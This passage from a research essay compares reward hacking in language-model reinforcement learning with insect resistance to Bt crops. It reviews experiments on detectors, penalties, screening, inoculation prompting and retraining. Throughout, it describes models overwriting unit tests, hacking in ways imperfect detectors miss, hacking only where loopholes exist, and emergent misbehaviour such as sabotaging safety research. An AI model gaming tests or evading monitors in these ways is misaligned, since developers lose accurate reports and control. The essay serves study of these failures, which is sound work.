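| Probe | 0% hacking | One run in three hacked |
| Language-model judge | No run above 20% hacking | Two runs in three hacked |

With true labels, models trained with either method solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. The researchers found this surprising and did not establish why. Less accurate detectors reduced performance, probably because they penalised or discarded good programs. At the same accuracy, screening reduced performance by about 2.3 percentage points less than a penalty did. The judge impaired learning under both methods.

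Hacking went above 20% in four of the screening runs and one of the penalty runs. Most runs either avoided hacking almost completely or ended with a hacking rate of 40–60%. We would expect selection to produce this split, because a hack with even a small advantage keeps spreading, while one at a disadvantage stays rare.

The one penalty run that failed used the labels with 90% accuracy. The average hacking rate for that setup was 15%, but only one of its three runs hacked. Hacks escaped detection 10% of the time and earned 0.8 points on average, including the format reward, while a failed honest attempt earned 0.5. If the detector also flags 10% of honest attempts, the formula gives a break-even penalty of 3.75 points on a problem the model never solves. The researchers had used a penalty of 3 and later suggested that 4 would probably have prevented the failure.

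They also tested inoculation prompting, which had left almost no gaming after training in the number game. Here, some models rarely hacked after training, while others did so almost every time. The most protective prompt also reduced coding performance the most.

### What more runs revealed

The larger study used ten seeds and 400 steps, and some of the first results did not hold up. Screening with true labels now failed in four of ten runs. If every run had a 40% chance of failing, three runs would all succeed about 22% of the time, so the three successes in the first benchmark may have been luck. The runs in that benchmark were also shorter.

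Penalties based on a probe or a judge also did worse, and the model learned to hack in most runs. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy and random errors matched or outperformed these real detectors, even when the real ones had been more accurate before training. This fits the argument about average accuracy, since only the real detectors missed some kinds of hack more consistently than others. A developer therefore needs to know both how many hacks a detector misses and which ones.

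Wong and colleagues also varied the other part of the formula, how often honest attempts succeed, by replacing some training problems with easier ones. This raised the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%. Without any detector, the share of runs in which the model hacked fell from 100% to 60%, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easy runs to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some of the hacking instead of just delaying it.

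In another environment, hacking spread even though it earned less than a correct answer. A model answering medical questions earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician and 0.5 for repeating a patient's mistaken suggestion. On the standard set of questions, it initially matched the physician only about a quarter of the time, so agreeing with the patient often earned more than an honest attempt. A penalty has to reduce the reward for hacking below what the model can earn honestly, which may be far less than the reward for a perfect answer.

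### Why screening lets related behaviour grow

Hacking could spread even when screening removed every hack, partly because of how the researchers defined a hack. They counted a response only if it overwrote the test, passed its own version, and failed the real one. Screening therefore kept responses that overwrote the test but also solved the problem, and responses that tried to overwrite it and failed. As these responses became more common, they made full hacks more likely too.

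The reward values may be another reason. Suppose the model solves a problem 20% of the time and nearly all its attempts are honest. The average reward is then 1.1 points. An honest wrong answer earns 0.5, which is 0.6 below average, so training makes it less likely. A wrong answer that successfully overwrites the test is excluded from the update, so it avoids this reduction. Correct answers earn the same whether or not they overwrite the test.

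Overwriting therefore protects the model from losing points when it is wrong, which is worth about 0.48 points per attempt (80% of 0.6). Screening with perfect labels can select for the habit that leads to hacking. Under a penalty of 3, a wrong answer that overwrites the test earns 0.5, the same as an honest failure, so the advantage disappears.

One remedy is to flag every attempt to overwrite the test, whether or not it works. Jiang and colleagues show that detectors need to be trained to do this. They measured how often a detector ranked a shortcut above an honest attempt at the same problem, where 50% is chance. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained only on successful exploits scored 13–65%. The same types of detector scored 95–99.8% when trained on all attempted shortcuts, including failed ones. In their later environments, Wong and colleagues combined screening with a probe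 that flagged suspicious responses more readily, which meant discarding more honest ones.

### When a penalty is too strong

In the ten-seed study, Wong and colleagues also varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for passing. The weakest penalties did not stop hacking, and stronger ones suppressed it more. At the highest weight, however, a penalty proportional to the detector's score caused 40% of the runs to collapse. The model stopped producing real solutions and gave useless answers, such as a program that only printed a greeting.

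In one of these runs, nearly all the flagged responses were honest. The useless answers were not penalized, so they scored better than honest failures and came to dominate. This is the closest these experiments come to competitive release, because the penalty suppressed the honest attempts that would normally have competed with the useless answers. Collapse was rare, occurring in 12 of the study's 670 runs.

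A penalty thus works only within a range of strengths. The minimum depends on honest failures and missed hacks, and the maximum depends on false alarms. If a detector is inaccurate enough, the minimum may exceed the maximum, so that no penalty works.

An intermediate drug dose is often the worst choice, but it is less clear that an intermediate penalty is. In *HACKTRACE*, the weakest penalty left cheating at about the same level as no penalty. But the overall cheating rate does not separately measure gaming that the detector misses, which is the closest equivalent of drug resistance. Optimising against an imperfect detector can reduce what it detects more than it reduces the behaviour itself, and Wong and colleagues found that this risk was greater with stronger penalties.

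### Penalties that adjust during training

Since the right strength depends on the model's changing abilities, a developer may prefer to let the penalty follow the measured rate of gaming. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start by comparing a trained model's answers with those of its predecessor, to estimate what training rewarded. They split this estimated reward into features and use known examples of gaming to identify the suspicious ones. In one of their methods, the penalty weight P then changes according to the rule

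new P = max(0, P + α·(h − ε))

where h is the measured contribution of the suspicious features, ε is the most the developer will tolerate, and α sets how quickly the penalty responds. The penalty grows while h is above the ceiling and shrinks while it is below.

Beigi and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed penalty on the same features and with a penalty for drifting from the earlier model.

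| Method | Gap between proxy and true reward | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Drift penalty | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Fixed penalty on suspicious features | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Adjusting penalty on suspicious features | 0.45 | 8.8% |

Knowing which features to penalise mattered far more than adjusting the strength of the penalty. The adjusting penalty's main advantage is that nobody has to choose its strength by hand. The method still needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of gaming, and it repairs a model after the original training instead of preventing the problem. The ceiling applies only to gaming that the features capture.

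If gaming becomes advantageous again whenever the penalty weakens, this rule will tend to hold gaming near the ceiling instead of eliminating it. A doctor may similarly contain an infection without eliminating it, because susceptible microbes compete with resistant ones. In training, honest behaviour already provides that competition, so the remaining gaming has no obvious benefit, and it could spread quickly if the developer later removed the penalty. The case for tolerating some gaming is that a weaker penalty does less damage to honest work.

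Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, kept the penalty strength fixed but changed what they penalised. They trained models for counselling and creative writing, using a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. Every five steps, another language model checked 32 recent responses for habits the reward model seemed to favour, and could write one new penalty. A judge then applied all current penalties to every response, and the system dropped a penalty once no sampled response triggered it.

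Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story came to contain the word "galactic". The reward model's score kept rising while results on separate tests of quality fell. With the changing penalties, the final counselling score was 3.80, compared with 3.37 without penalties, and the writing score was 60.5, compared with 54.8. Both were higher than the best scores reached at any point without penalties.

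The system wrote 20 penalties for counselling. Some of the rarer habits disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end. Like repeated patching, this method depends on noticing each new form of gaming, which is the second model's job here, but the correction comes within a few steps, before a habit has had long to spread. A dropped penalty offers no protection if the habit returns.

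### Penalties that need no detector

Some penalties avoid this dependence by restricting how the model changes instead of trying to identify gaming. The ordinary drift penalty is one example, but it holds back new skills as well as new hacks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies a drift penalty only to the model's predictions of the words in the prompt and leaves its response free to change. Across three tasks, hacking stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training. True accuracy stayed the same or improved.

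*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested another KL penalty on coding tasks with the same loophole, which let the model overwrite the test function. Without the penalty, hacking reached 49.8% under the prompt used in training. The penalty suppressed hacking under every prompt tested and preserved the accuracy gained from reinforcement learning.

These results are hard to explain if behaviours compete only on reward, because the penalties did not target hacking specifically or change its reward. The penalties seem to work by making it harder for training to reach the hack. If so, they may fail when the hack is already common before training, since the AI system would not have to change much to use it.

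## What circumvention costs, and whether it reverses

A developer has to impose a penalty, but resistance can be a disadvantage even without one. According to Carrière and Tabashnik, insects become resistant to Bt mostly through mutations that damage a gut protein, so that less of the toxin binds to it. The protein presumably has a normal use, and insects without a working version may grow more slowly or lay fewer eggs. This disadvantage in places without the toxin is called the fitness cost of resistance. If it is large, resistance should decline once farmers stop using Bt. If circumvention brings a similar disadvantage, a constraint could recover after the developer closes the loophole.

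### Why a cost may do little while resistance is rare

Insects have two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Suppose a resistance allele, the version of a gene that confers resistance, makes up a share q of all copies of that gene. If the insects mate at random, a share 2q(1 − q) of them have one resistance allele and a share q² have two. At q = 0.001, about one insect in 500 has one resistance allele, and one in a million has two.

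Many of the fitness losses from resistance are recessive, meaning they affect only insects with two resistance alleles. If the loss is c and resistance alleles have frequency q, selection removes a fraction of about c·q of them each generation. If c is 30% and q is 0.001, that is 0.03%. It would be about 30% if insects with a single resistance allele also suffered the full loss. Losses in these insects therefore matter most early on, when nearly all resistance alleles are in insects with just one.

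Susceptibility also returns slowly when the fitness reduction from resistance is recessive. Without the toxin, a 30% reduction would take about 33 generations to lower the allele's share from 50% to 10%, and about 300 more to lower it to 1%.

The disadvantage of being resistant may also disappear. A compensatory mutation is a second genetic change that repairs the damage done by the first without restoring susceptibility. Insects with both changes do as well as susceptible ones on untreated plants, so withdrawing the treatment no longer selects against resistance. Only resistant insects benefit from the repair, so the longer resistance stays common, the more chance the repair has to arise and spread.

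### Costs in the field

Carrière and Tabashnik tested whether pests with higher costs have evolved practical resistance more slowly. They collected 98 comparisons of resistant and susceptible strains from 66 studies of nine species. The average cost was 14% for pests that had evolved practical resistance in the country concerned and 30% for pests that had not.

This difference depends on leaving out one species, the sugarcane borer. With it included, the averages were 14% and 21%, and chance could easily explain the gap. There was a reason to exclude it. Resistant borers and their hybrid offspring often did better than the susceptible strain, which suggests inbreeding had weakened that strain. But even without the borer, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.054 in a one-sided test).

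The hybrid offspring of resistant and susceptible parents, which have a single resistance allele, showed no loss of fitness on average. The measured losses were thus mostly recessive, and recessive losses do little to remove a rare allele.

The evidence was stronger for incomplete resistance, meaning that resistant insects still do worse on a Bt crop than on an ordinary one. Their survival on Bt plants was 76% of their survival on ordinary plants among pests with practical resistance, and 43% among pests without it.

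Carrière and Tabashnik then used simulations to test how much each factor matters. The table shows how many generations a resistance allele takes to rise from 1 in 1,000 copies of the gene to half of them when a tenth of the land has no Bt crop.

| Protection from a single resistance allele | Fitness cost | Survival on Bt plants, relative to ordinary plants | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 129 |
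| None | 30% | 100% | 133 |
| None | 0% | 43% | 296 |
| None | 30% | 43% | 321 |
| Partial | 14% | 76% | 8 |

Raising the fitness penalty for resistance from zero to 30% adds only four generations if resistance is complete. Lowering resistant insects' survival on the Bt crop to 43% adds 167 generations. Both matter much less than whether one resistance allele gives any protection. The fitness penalty made a large difference in only a few simulations, in which most of the land had no Bt crop and resistant insects were therefore often subject to it.

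Carrière and Tabashnik suggest that costs may also be low because a toxin has only a weak effect on some pests to begin with. A small genetic change would then be enough for resistance, and that change might have a low cost and work with a single allele.

The western corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat maize roots, fits this description. Bt maize does not give rootworms a high dose of toxin, and farmers in Iowa saw resistance in 2009, six years after the first such maize went on sale. Gassmann (2021) reports in *Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* that resistant rootworms typically withstand 2.5 to 19 times as much toxin as susceptible ones. Pests that face a high dose can need to withstand more than 500 times as much, and larger changes tend to reduce fitness more.

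The measured cost of Bt resistance in rootworm varies by strain. Among strains that became resistant in the field, researchers found a cost in Cresco and Elma but not in Hopkinton or Monona. Another experiment tracked resistance over several generations without Bt maize and did find a cost in Hopkinton. Measuring growth and egg numbers can therefore miss a cost that selection acts on. Even so, resistance lasted for at least six generations without exposure, equivalent to six years in the field.

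The type of fitness cost, as well as its size, affects how fast resistance evolves. Hackett and Bonsall (2016), in *Type of fitness cost influences the rate of evolution of resistance*, modelled a farm manager who decides each season how much land to plant with Bt crops. In one version, resistant insects lay fewer eggs, and in the other they are more sensitive to crowding by the same fraction. The manager could safely plant more Bt crops when resistance reduced egg numbers, because that cost applies every season. A crowding cost applies only when there are many insects, and successful pest control keeps their numbers down. Other costs may appear only at certain temperatures, on certain plants or in the presence of disease.

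### What a hack could cost a model

Dominance has no obvious counterpart in a trained model, because behaviours in a policy do not come in pairs. Each attempt that uses a hack gets its own reward, so a cost can count against even a rare hack. But training acts slowly on behaviour that the policy seldom tries. The waiting times given earlier for a successful behaviour to rise from 1% to half also apply in reverse to a hack that earns 0 while everything else earns 1. Such a hack takes over 20 times as long to fall from half to 1% under plain policy gradient as under natural policy gradient. Once the hack is rare, plain policy gradient removes it much as selection removes an allele whose cost is recessive, at a rate proportional to the square of its share.

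The most obvious harm from circumvention is lost ability at the real task. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on mathematics problems whose prompts included hints that gave away the answers. The model learned to copy the hints and failed when the researchers removed or replaced them.

That is a serious loss for anyone who wants to use the model, but it is a fitness cost only if it lowers reward during training. While the hint is present, copying earns full reward and the missing skill makes no difference. In the run where a model overwrote its tests, problem-solving faded for this reason. A developer could measure a large loss of ability after training and wrongly conclude that it had slowed the hack's spread.

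Models may also waste effort looking for loopholes that do not exist. This would reduce reward on clean tasks if it used up time or attempts that honest work needed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found little sign of this. Making a set of agent tasks harder to exploit, without retraining the models, cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate went from 83.2% to 82.8%. However, exploits were rare to begin with, so a loss confined to the models or tasks that relied on them might not show up in the average.

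A model may also avoid the penalty by hacking only where a loophole exists. An insect has the same gut on every plant, whereas a language model can read its instructions and files before it acts. Khalifa and colleagues found that, after inoculation prompting, gaming almost vanished once the prompt no longer described the loophole. Such context-dependent hacking carries no penalty on clean tasks, so training on them may do little to remove it.

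Hacks can also do badly at first because the model has not yet found a version that works. *From Rebound to Remedy* trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. Many attempts did so from the start, but the new tests still checked the model's own program, which usually failed them. After about 10 steps, the models turned to solving the problems honestly. They seldom succeeded, and from about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that the tests always passed. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

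The early hack resembles incomplete resistance because it did badly even where the loophole was open. An improved version removed that disadvantage and became dominant, much as a compensatory mutation restores the fitness lost to a resistance mutation. Gaming can therefore decline and return while the loophole stays open.

The decline in hacking lasted longer when honest solutions earned more reward. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept working honestly and never returned to hacking, although Llama did return to it. The researchers also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, and hacking came back sooner when the limit was lower.

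### Anthropic's experiment and the effect of safety training

Later training can also give less reward to a model that has learned to hack. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The experiment used coding environments with exploitable tests, taken from Anthropic's own model training. The models learned about the possible hacks either from the prompt or from synthetic documents in earlier training.

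As the models learned to hack, they also began to misbehave on unrelated tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) lists cooperation with malicious actors, sabotage of safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that results from training on something narrow. The other behaviour spread without earning any reward itself, as a neutral gene can spread when it sits beside a useful one.

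MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the hacking models safety training based on human preferences. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misbehaviour disappeared from tests resembling ordinary chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. The safety training had used chat-like prompts, so it probably imposed little or no penalty on misbehaviour elsewhere. Hackett and Bonsall's crowding cost is weak for a similar reason, because it applies only under some of the conditions the insects meet.

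These figures measure the wider misbehaviour, so they do not show whether safety training also reduced hacking. A model may keep exploiting tests while becoming polite and harmless in conversation.

Inoculation prompting, here telling the model that hacking was acceptable, worked better against the wider misbehaviour, which fell by 75–90% even though the model still learned to hack. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from their pretraining text to associate hacking with bad character, and that the instruction interrupts this association. In terms of selection, hacking keeps its advantage, but fewer other traits spread with it.

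The method worked only if the instruction was present while the model made its own attempts. Adding the instruction to finished attempts and then fine-tuning a model on them did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. Anthropic has since adopted inoculation prompting. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites company reports that describe its use in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

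Jose and Stastny reproduced the main results with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, gave the model hints about the available hacks, and trained it for 24 steps of GRPO. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to hack, but did not rise in runs where it never learned. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

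They also tried to protect a model before it learned to hack, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a helpful way to find faults. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it misbehaved more than models without this preparation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's stated view of hacking is therefore a poor guide to what other misbehaviour will develop when it learns to hack.

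Attempts in other models to reproduce emergent misalignment from hacking have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny mention an attempt by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

Dubiński and colleagues show that the protection may also depend on the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that explained this behaviour. When later tests on other subjects included the same prompt, 11.6% of answers were misaligned if the model had trained on its own responses, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. In a similar test, training on reasoning as well as answers reduced the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic's models used reasoning and learned from their own attempts, which may help explain Anthropic's better results.

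### Does gaming return after retraining?

Few experiments measure reversal directly. None seems to have run the full sequence with reinforcement learning: training a model until it hacks, closing the loophole, training the model on clean tasks, and then reopening the loophole to time how quickly the hacking returns. The closest evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on good and bad examples, and most of those studies measure general misbehaviour rather than gaming.

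Some of this evidence suggests that reversal is easy. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a small number of correct examples, even ones unrelated to code, suppressed the misbehaviour caused by training on insecure code. However, the paper limits this conclusion to emergent misalignment.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to sharply reduce misaligned answers. The second round of risky advice then had little effect, but the safe answers had been much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

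Retraining can also leave a small amount of misaligned behavior in place. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the standard tests, but they were about ten times as common, at 0.41%, when the prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled the code. That rate is still low, but the hack in *Steering RL Training* became dominant from an even lower starting rate. If clean training leaves a hack at a similar level, it may look successful and still leave the hack common enough for selection to amplify.

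Repeated reversals may also become less effective. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) put a Llama 3.1 model through five rounds of harmful and corrective training. With one set of corrective data, the first correction lowered a measure of unsafe answers from 0.74 to 0.63, but in later rounds the measure settled at about 0.77 after both harmful and corrective training. Corrections worked best when they used the harmful dataset with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. Even then, the model became less unsafe after harmful training and less safe after corrective training than it had in earlier rounds.

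By contrast, the formula for natural policy gradient predicts that equal and opposite rewards over the same number of steps would return the policy to its starting point. The experiment used a different kind of training, so it is not a direct test of this prediction, but it gives some reason to doubt that the effects of a model's earlier training can be fully reversed this way.

Closing the loophole might also not restore honest behaviour. Jose and Stastny point out that once nearly every attempt hacks successfully, GRPO has almost no differences in reward to learn from, and the model stops changing. If the developer then closes the loophole, every attempt may fail, which again leaves no differences to learn from. Learning could resume only once some attempts succeeded honestly, so the developer might first have to supply worked examples or return to an earlier copy of the model.

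Developers may be able to avoid the problem by deleting what the model learned from hacking. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trained a model with a removable set of extra parameters meant to absorb hacking. The model used one kind of hack in up to 38% of attempts before the researchers deleted these parameters, and hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero afterwards. The method also worked when a detector recognised only some hacks. When the researchers instead used the same kind of detector for penalties or screening, the model kept hacking, almost entirely in ways the detector missed. However, these results come from a model with only 135 million parameters.

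The missing reinforcement learning experiment would show whether retraining does more than make a hack rare. At the average rate in *Steering RL Training*, a hack that clean training had left at 1% would need about 110 steps to reach half of all attempts, compared with about 170 steps from its original rate of 0.09%. A much faster return would suggest that the model had remained readier to hack than its 1% rate indicated. If the hack took much longer than 110 steps to return, clean training would have given some lasting protection.

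## Refuges that relieve the pressure

Resistance puts insects at a disadvantage only where the treatment is absent, so farmers who want to use that disadvantage have to leave some land untreated. Biologists call this land a refuge if susceptible insects can survive and breed there. Refuges are the main way to delay resistance to Bt crops. They depend even more on how insects inherit resistance than on the disadvantage it brings, which makes them hard to copy in AI training.

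### How mating delays resistance

The high-dose/refuge strategy combines a refuge with Bt plants toxic enough to kill insects that have only one resistance allele. Suppose resistance alleles make up 1 in 1,000 copies of the gene, the top of the range that *Landscape configurations of refuge areas that delay the evolution of resistance* gives for two moth species before Bt crops. Among a million insects, about 2,000 would have one resistance allele and only one would have two.

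If 80% of the insects feed on Bt plants, nearly all of those die, including the ones with a single resistance allele. On average, fewer than one survives on the Bt plants, compared with 200,000 in the refuge. Any resistant survivor will almost certainly mate with a susceptible insect. Their offspring will each inherit one resistance allele and die if they feed on the Bt crop. Without a refuge, resistant insects could mate only with each other, and all their offspring would be resistant.

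Carrière and Tabashnik describe this as a reduction in heritability, because most offspring of resistant insects are not resistant. The simulations described earlier also varied the size of the refuge. In the table, resistance carries no disadvantage and fully protects insects with two resistance alleles. The figures again show how many generations it takes for the frequency of resistance alleles to rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2.

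| Refuge share | One allele gives no protection | One allele gives about a quarter of full protection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70 | 5 |
| 10% | 129 | 7 |
| 20% | 270 | 10 |

When one allele gives partial protection, even a 50% refuge delays resistance for only 29 generations.

### When the dose is too low

Even slight protection from one resistance allele matters because far more insects carry one copy than two. When the allele's frequency is 1 in 1,000, insects with one copy need a survival rate of only 0.1% on the Bt crop to pass on as many resistance alleles as the fully resistant insects with two copies.

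Campagne, Smouse and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of violated high‐dose refuge assumptions on evolution of Bt resistance*, worked out the consequences mathematically. They combined two departures from the ideal into one quantity:

ε = F + h − F·h

Here h is the share of full protection that one resistance allele gives, and F measures how much more often resistant insects mate with each other than they would by chance. While the frequency q of resistance alleles is low, these departures make resistance evolve about 1 + ε/q times as fast. At q = 0.001, an ε of 1% makes it evolve about 11 times as fast.

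In one of their examples, 80% of the land is planted with a Bt crop and resistance alleles start at a frequency of 1 in 10,000. Under ideal conditions, the alleles take about 2,500 generations to reach 1 in 10, but they take only about 30 if h and F are both 2.5%.

Departures this small are hard to detect. Many genetic studies of moths could detect non-random mating only if F was above about 10%. European corn borers often mate within 50 metres of where they emerge, which may raise F to about 5%. Resistant insects can also develop more slowly than susceptible ones, so the two groups become adults at different times and resistant insects mate with each other.

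The United States officially defines a high dose as one that kills 99.99% of susceptible insects in the field, which should kill about 95% of those with one resistance allele. Campagne and colleagues calculate that if the other 5% survive, the refuge must cover more than a quarter of the land to keep the frequency of resistance alleles below 10% for 40 generations, starting from 1 in 1,000. Recommended refuges in the United States have ranged from about 5% to 50%. A 5% refuge would meet that goal only if fewer than 0.7% of insects with one resistance allele survived.

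### The record in the field

The strategy has mostly worked where its conditions held. Carrière and Tabashnik report that one resistance allele gave some protection in all five cases of practical resistance in an earlier review, but gave no protection in six of the nine cases where resistant insects stayed below 1%. *Dominance and fitness costs of insect resistance to genetically modified Bacillus thuringiensis* (Huang, 2020) reports the same pattern in 13 cases of resistance to a single toxin. One allele gave an average of 63% of full protection in the six cases with field control problems and 11% in the seven without. These comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of dominance from other differences between pests, such as their initial sensitivity to the toxin.

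Most of the 26 known cases of practical resistance were on Bt maize. Practical resistance had developed in half of the monitored cases on Bt maize (19 of 38), compared with about a fifth of those on Bt cotton (6 of 31). According to *Seven Years of Monitoring Susceptibility to Cry1Ab and Cry1F*, resistance has left only two, one or no effective toxins against some major pests.

Campagne and colleagues also used monitoring data to estimate how fast resistance evolved, measured as the average change in log-odds per generation, which is the selection coefficient used earlier, applied to resistance alleles. It was between 0.066 and 0.093 in four populations where Bt crops still worked, so the odds doubled roughly every seven to eleven generations. In the cotton pest *Helicoverpa zea*, it was at least 0.27 for one toxin and 0.47 for another. The first Bt toxins were never a high dose for this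 pest, and *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries* (Showalter, Heuberger and colleagues, 2009) reports that they were generally less effective against *Helicoverpa* species than against other bollworms.

The African stem borer, a moth whose larvae eat maize, shows that even a very large refuge can fail. In the part of South Africa where it became resistant, Bt maize covered less than 30% of the maize area between 1998 and 2004. But one copy of the resistance allele was enough to confer resistance, and researchers found no fitness cost. With these values, Campagne and colleagues' model predicts that resistance alleles would reach a frequency of 10% in about 11 to 16 generations, close to the roughly 14 implied by field data.

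Pink bollworm, a cotton pest, has evolved practical resistance to Bt cotton in India but not in the United States, where farmers planted refuges. Carrière, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Governing evolution*, report that the first approved Bt cotton in India went on sale in 2002 and that researchers observed resistance in 2009. Only approved seed came with seed for a refuge, and farmers bought many unauthorised varieties.

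China also introduced Bt cotton without requiring refuges, and pink bollworm there showed early signs of resistance. From 2009, growers increasingly planted seed from self-pollinated Bt hybrids because it was cheaper. A quarter of the plants grown from such seed have no Bt gene, so farmers accidentally planted a refuge. Resistance then declined, although this was not a controlled experiment. A decline is plausible in this species. Carrière and Tabashnik estimated that resistance reduced the fitness of American strains on ordinary cotton by about 20%, and resistant insects survived less than half as well on Bt cotton as on ordinary cotton.

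Some evidence suggests that refuges can also help when one allele is enough for resistance. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* reports this for a pest that feeds on many crops, so fields of other plants can serve as refuges. The South African case suggests that such a refuge only delays resistance unless resistance also carries a fitness cost or some other disadvantage.

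### Why growers plant too little

A grower who plants a refuge loses crops to insects right away, while the benefit comes later and goes mostly to other growers. Carrière and colleagues compare Bt susceptibility in insects to a shared natural resource that each user has a reason to overuse. Seed companies earn more from patented Bt seed, so they have less reason to improve ordinary varieties, which makes refuges less attractive to plant.

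Enforcement can be weak even where refuges are compulsory. In the United States, each seed company must keep a list of growers who break the refuge rules twice within five years, and must refuse to sell them Bt seed that requires a separate refuge. Those growers can still buy from another company. A grower can also plant a refuge and then spray it with insecticide, killing the susceptible insects it was meant to protect.

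Mixing ordinary seed into bags of Bt seed avoids most of these problems, since growers no longer decide whether to plant a refuge. Models give conflicting results on whether such mixtures delay resistance as well as separate refuges do.

### A refuge without mating

Behaviours in an AI model do not mate, so a closer comparison is a population in which each variant simply copies itself. Suppose susceptible variants lose a fraction k of their success under treatment, and resistant variants lose a fraction c everywhere. If a share ρ of the environment is a refuge, the average success of a susceptible variant is 1 − k(1 − ρ), and that of a resistant one is 1 − c. The selection coefficient of resistance is then

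s = ln[(1 − c) / (1 − k(1 − ρ))]

and resistance declines when

c > k(1 − ρ)

The table uses k = 0.2 and c = 0.05, with resistance starting at 0.1% of the population.

| Refuge share ρ | Generations until half are resistant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 128 |
| 0.7 | About 650 |
| 0.75 | Resistance stays at 0.1% |
| 0.9 | Resistance declines, its odds halving every 22 generations |

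Small refuges help only a little, but each increase helps more as the refuge's share approaches 0.75. If resistance carried no fitness penalty (c = 0), it would spread however large the refuge was, as long as any treatment remained.

Without mating, a refuge gives little protection against a strong treatment. If the treatment kills every susceptible insect outside the refuge (k = 1), resistance does not reduce fitness, and the refuge covers 20% of the land, half the population is resistant after about four generations. In the simulations with mating, a refuge of the same size delayed resistance for 270 generations when one copy of the resistance allele gave no protection. Refuges on farms therefore succeed mostly because of mating, which AI training lacks.

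Three practices in AI development might still work like refuges: training on some tasks that have no loopholes, permitting the unwanted behaviour during training, and keeping some evaluations out of selection.

### Training on tasks without loopholes

Suppose gaming earns 0.1 more reward than honest work where a loophole exists and 0.2 less where none does. If a share x of the tasks have no loophole, gaming declines when

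0.2x > 0.1(1 − x)

which means when x is more than one third. In general, the necessary share is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

The better a model is at honest work, the smaller the share of loophole-free tasks needed for honest attempts to outscore hacking. Suppose a hack always passes on tasks with a loophole and always fails on the others, while an honest attempt passes with probability q on every task. Compared with honest attempts, hacking then gains 1 − q on the tasks with loopholes and loses q on the others, so the share without loopholes has to exceed 1 − q. That share must be above 80% for a model that honestly solves 20% of the tasks, and above 20% for one that solves 80%.

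Tasks that are too hard for the model to ever solve honestly do not relieve the pressure to hack, even if they have no loophole. Hacks and honest attempts both get no reward, so training on these tasks does not select against hacking. A developer who fills the refuge with the hardest problems may therefore get almost no protection from it.

Unlike a farmer, a developer sets the whole mix of tasks and benefits directly. Much training may already contain a large refuge. Anthropic's review, mentioned earlier, flagged just over a tenth of its training environments. If the other nine tenths had no loopholes, a hack tried everywhere would spread only if it gained about nine times as much reward in the average flagged environment as it lost in the average unflagged one. The review probably missed some loopholes, but hacks that spread in such a mix are still likely to lose little reward elsewhere,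 or to appear mainly where they work.

A model can avoid this loss by learning which tasks have loopholes. In the first example, suppose it tries the hack on every task with a loophole but on only a tenth of the others. Its average loss on tasks without loopholes falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the share of such tasks needed to remove the hack's advantage rises from one third to five sixths. If the model never tries the hack on a task without a loophole, no share is large enough.

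The model may easily learn the difference between the two sets of tasks. In the six small environments of *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, for example, a rule determines which prompts the model can hack. Developers could make the difference harder to learn by using the same kinds of problem, file names and instructions in both sets and changing only whether the loophole works. Ofria's organisms illustrate the risk, since they slowed down only when they received the inputs used in the test.

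No one seems to have varied the share of loophole-free tasks in reinforcement learning to see when gaming declines. The nearest evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions on other subjects, but it gave some when the researchers changed the same questions to involve the sea. For example, a question about being bored on a fishing trip produced misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, while the road trip version produced none.

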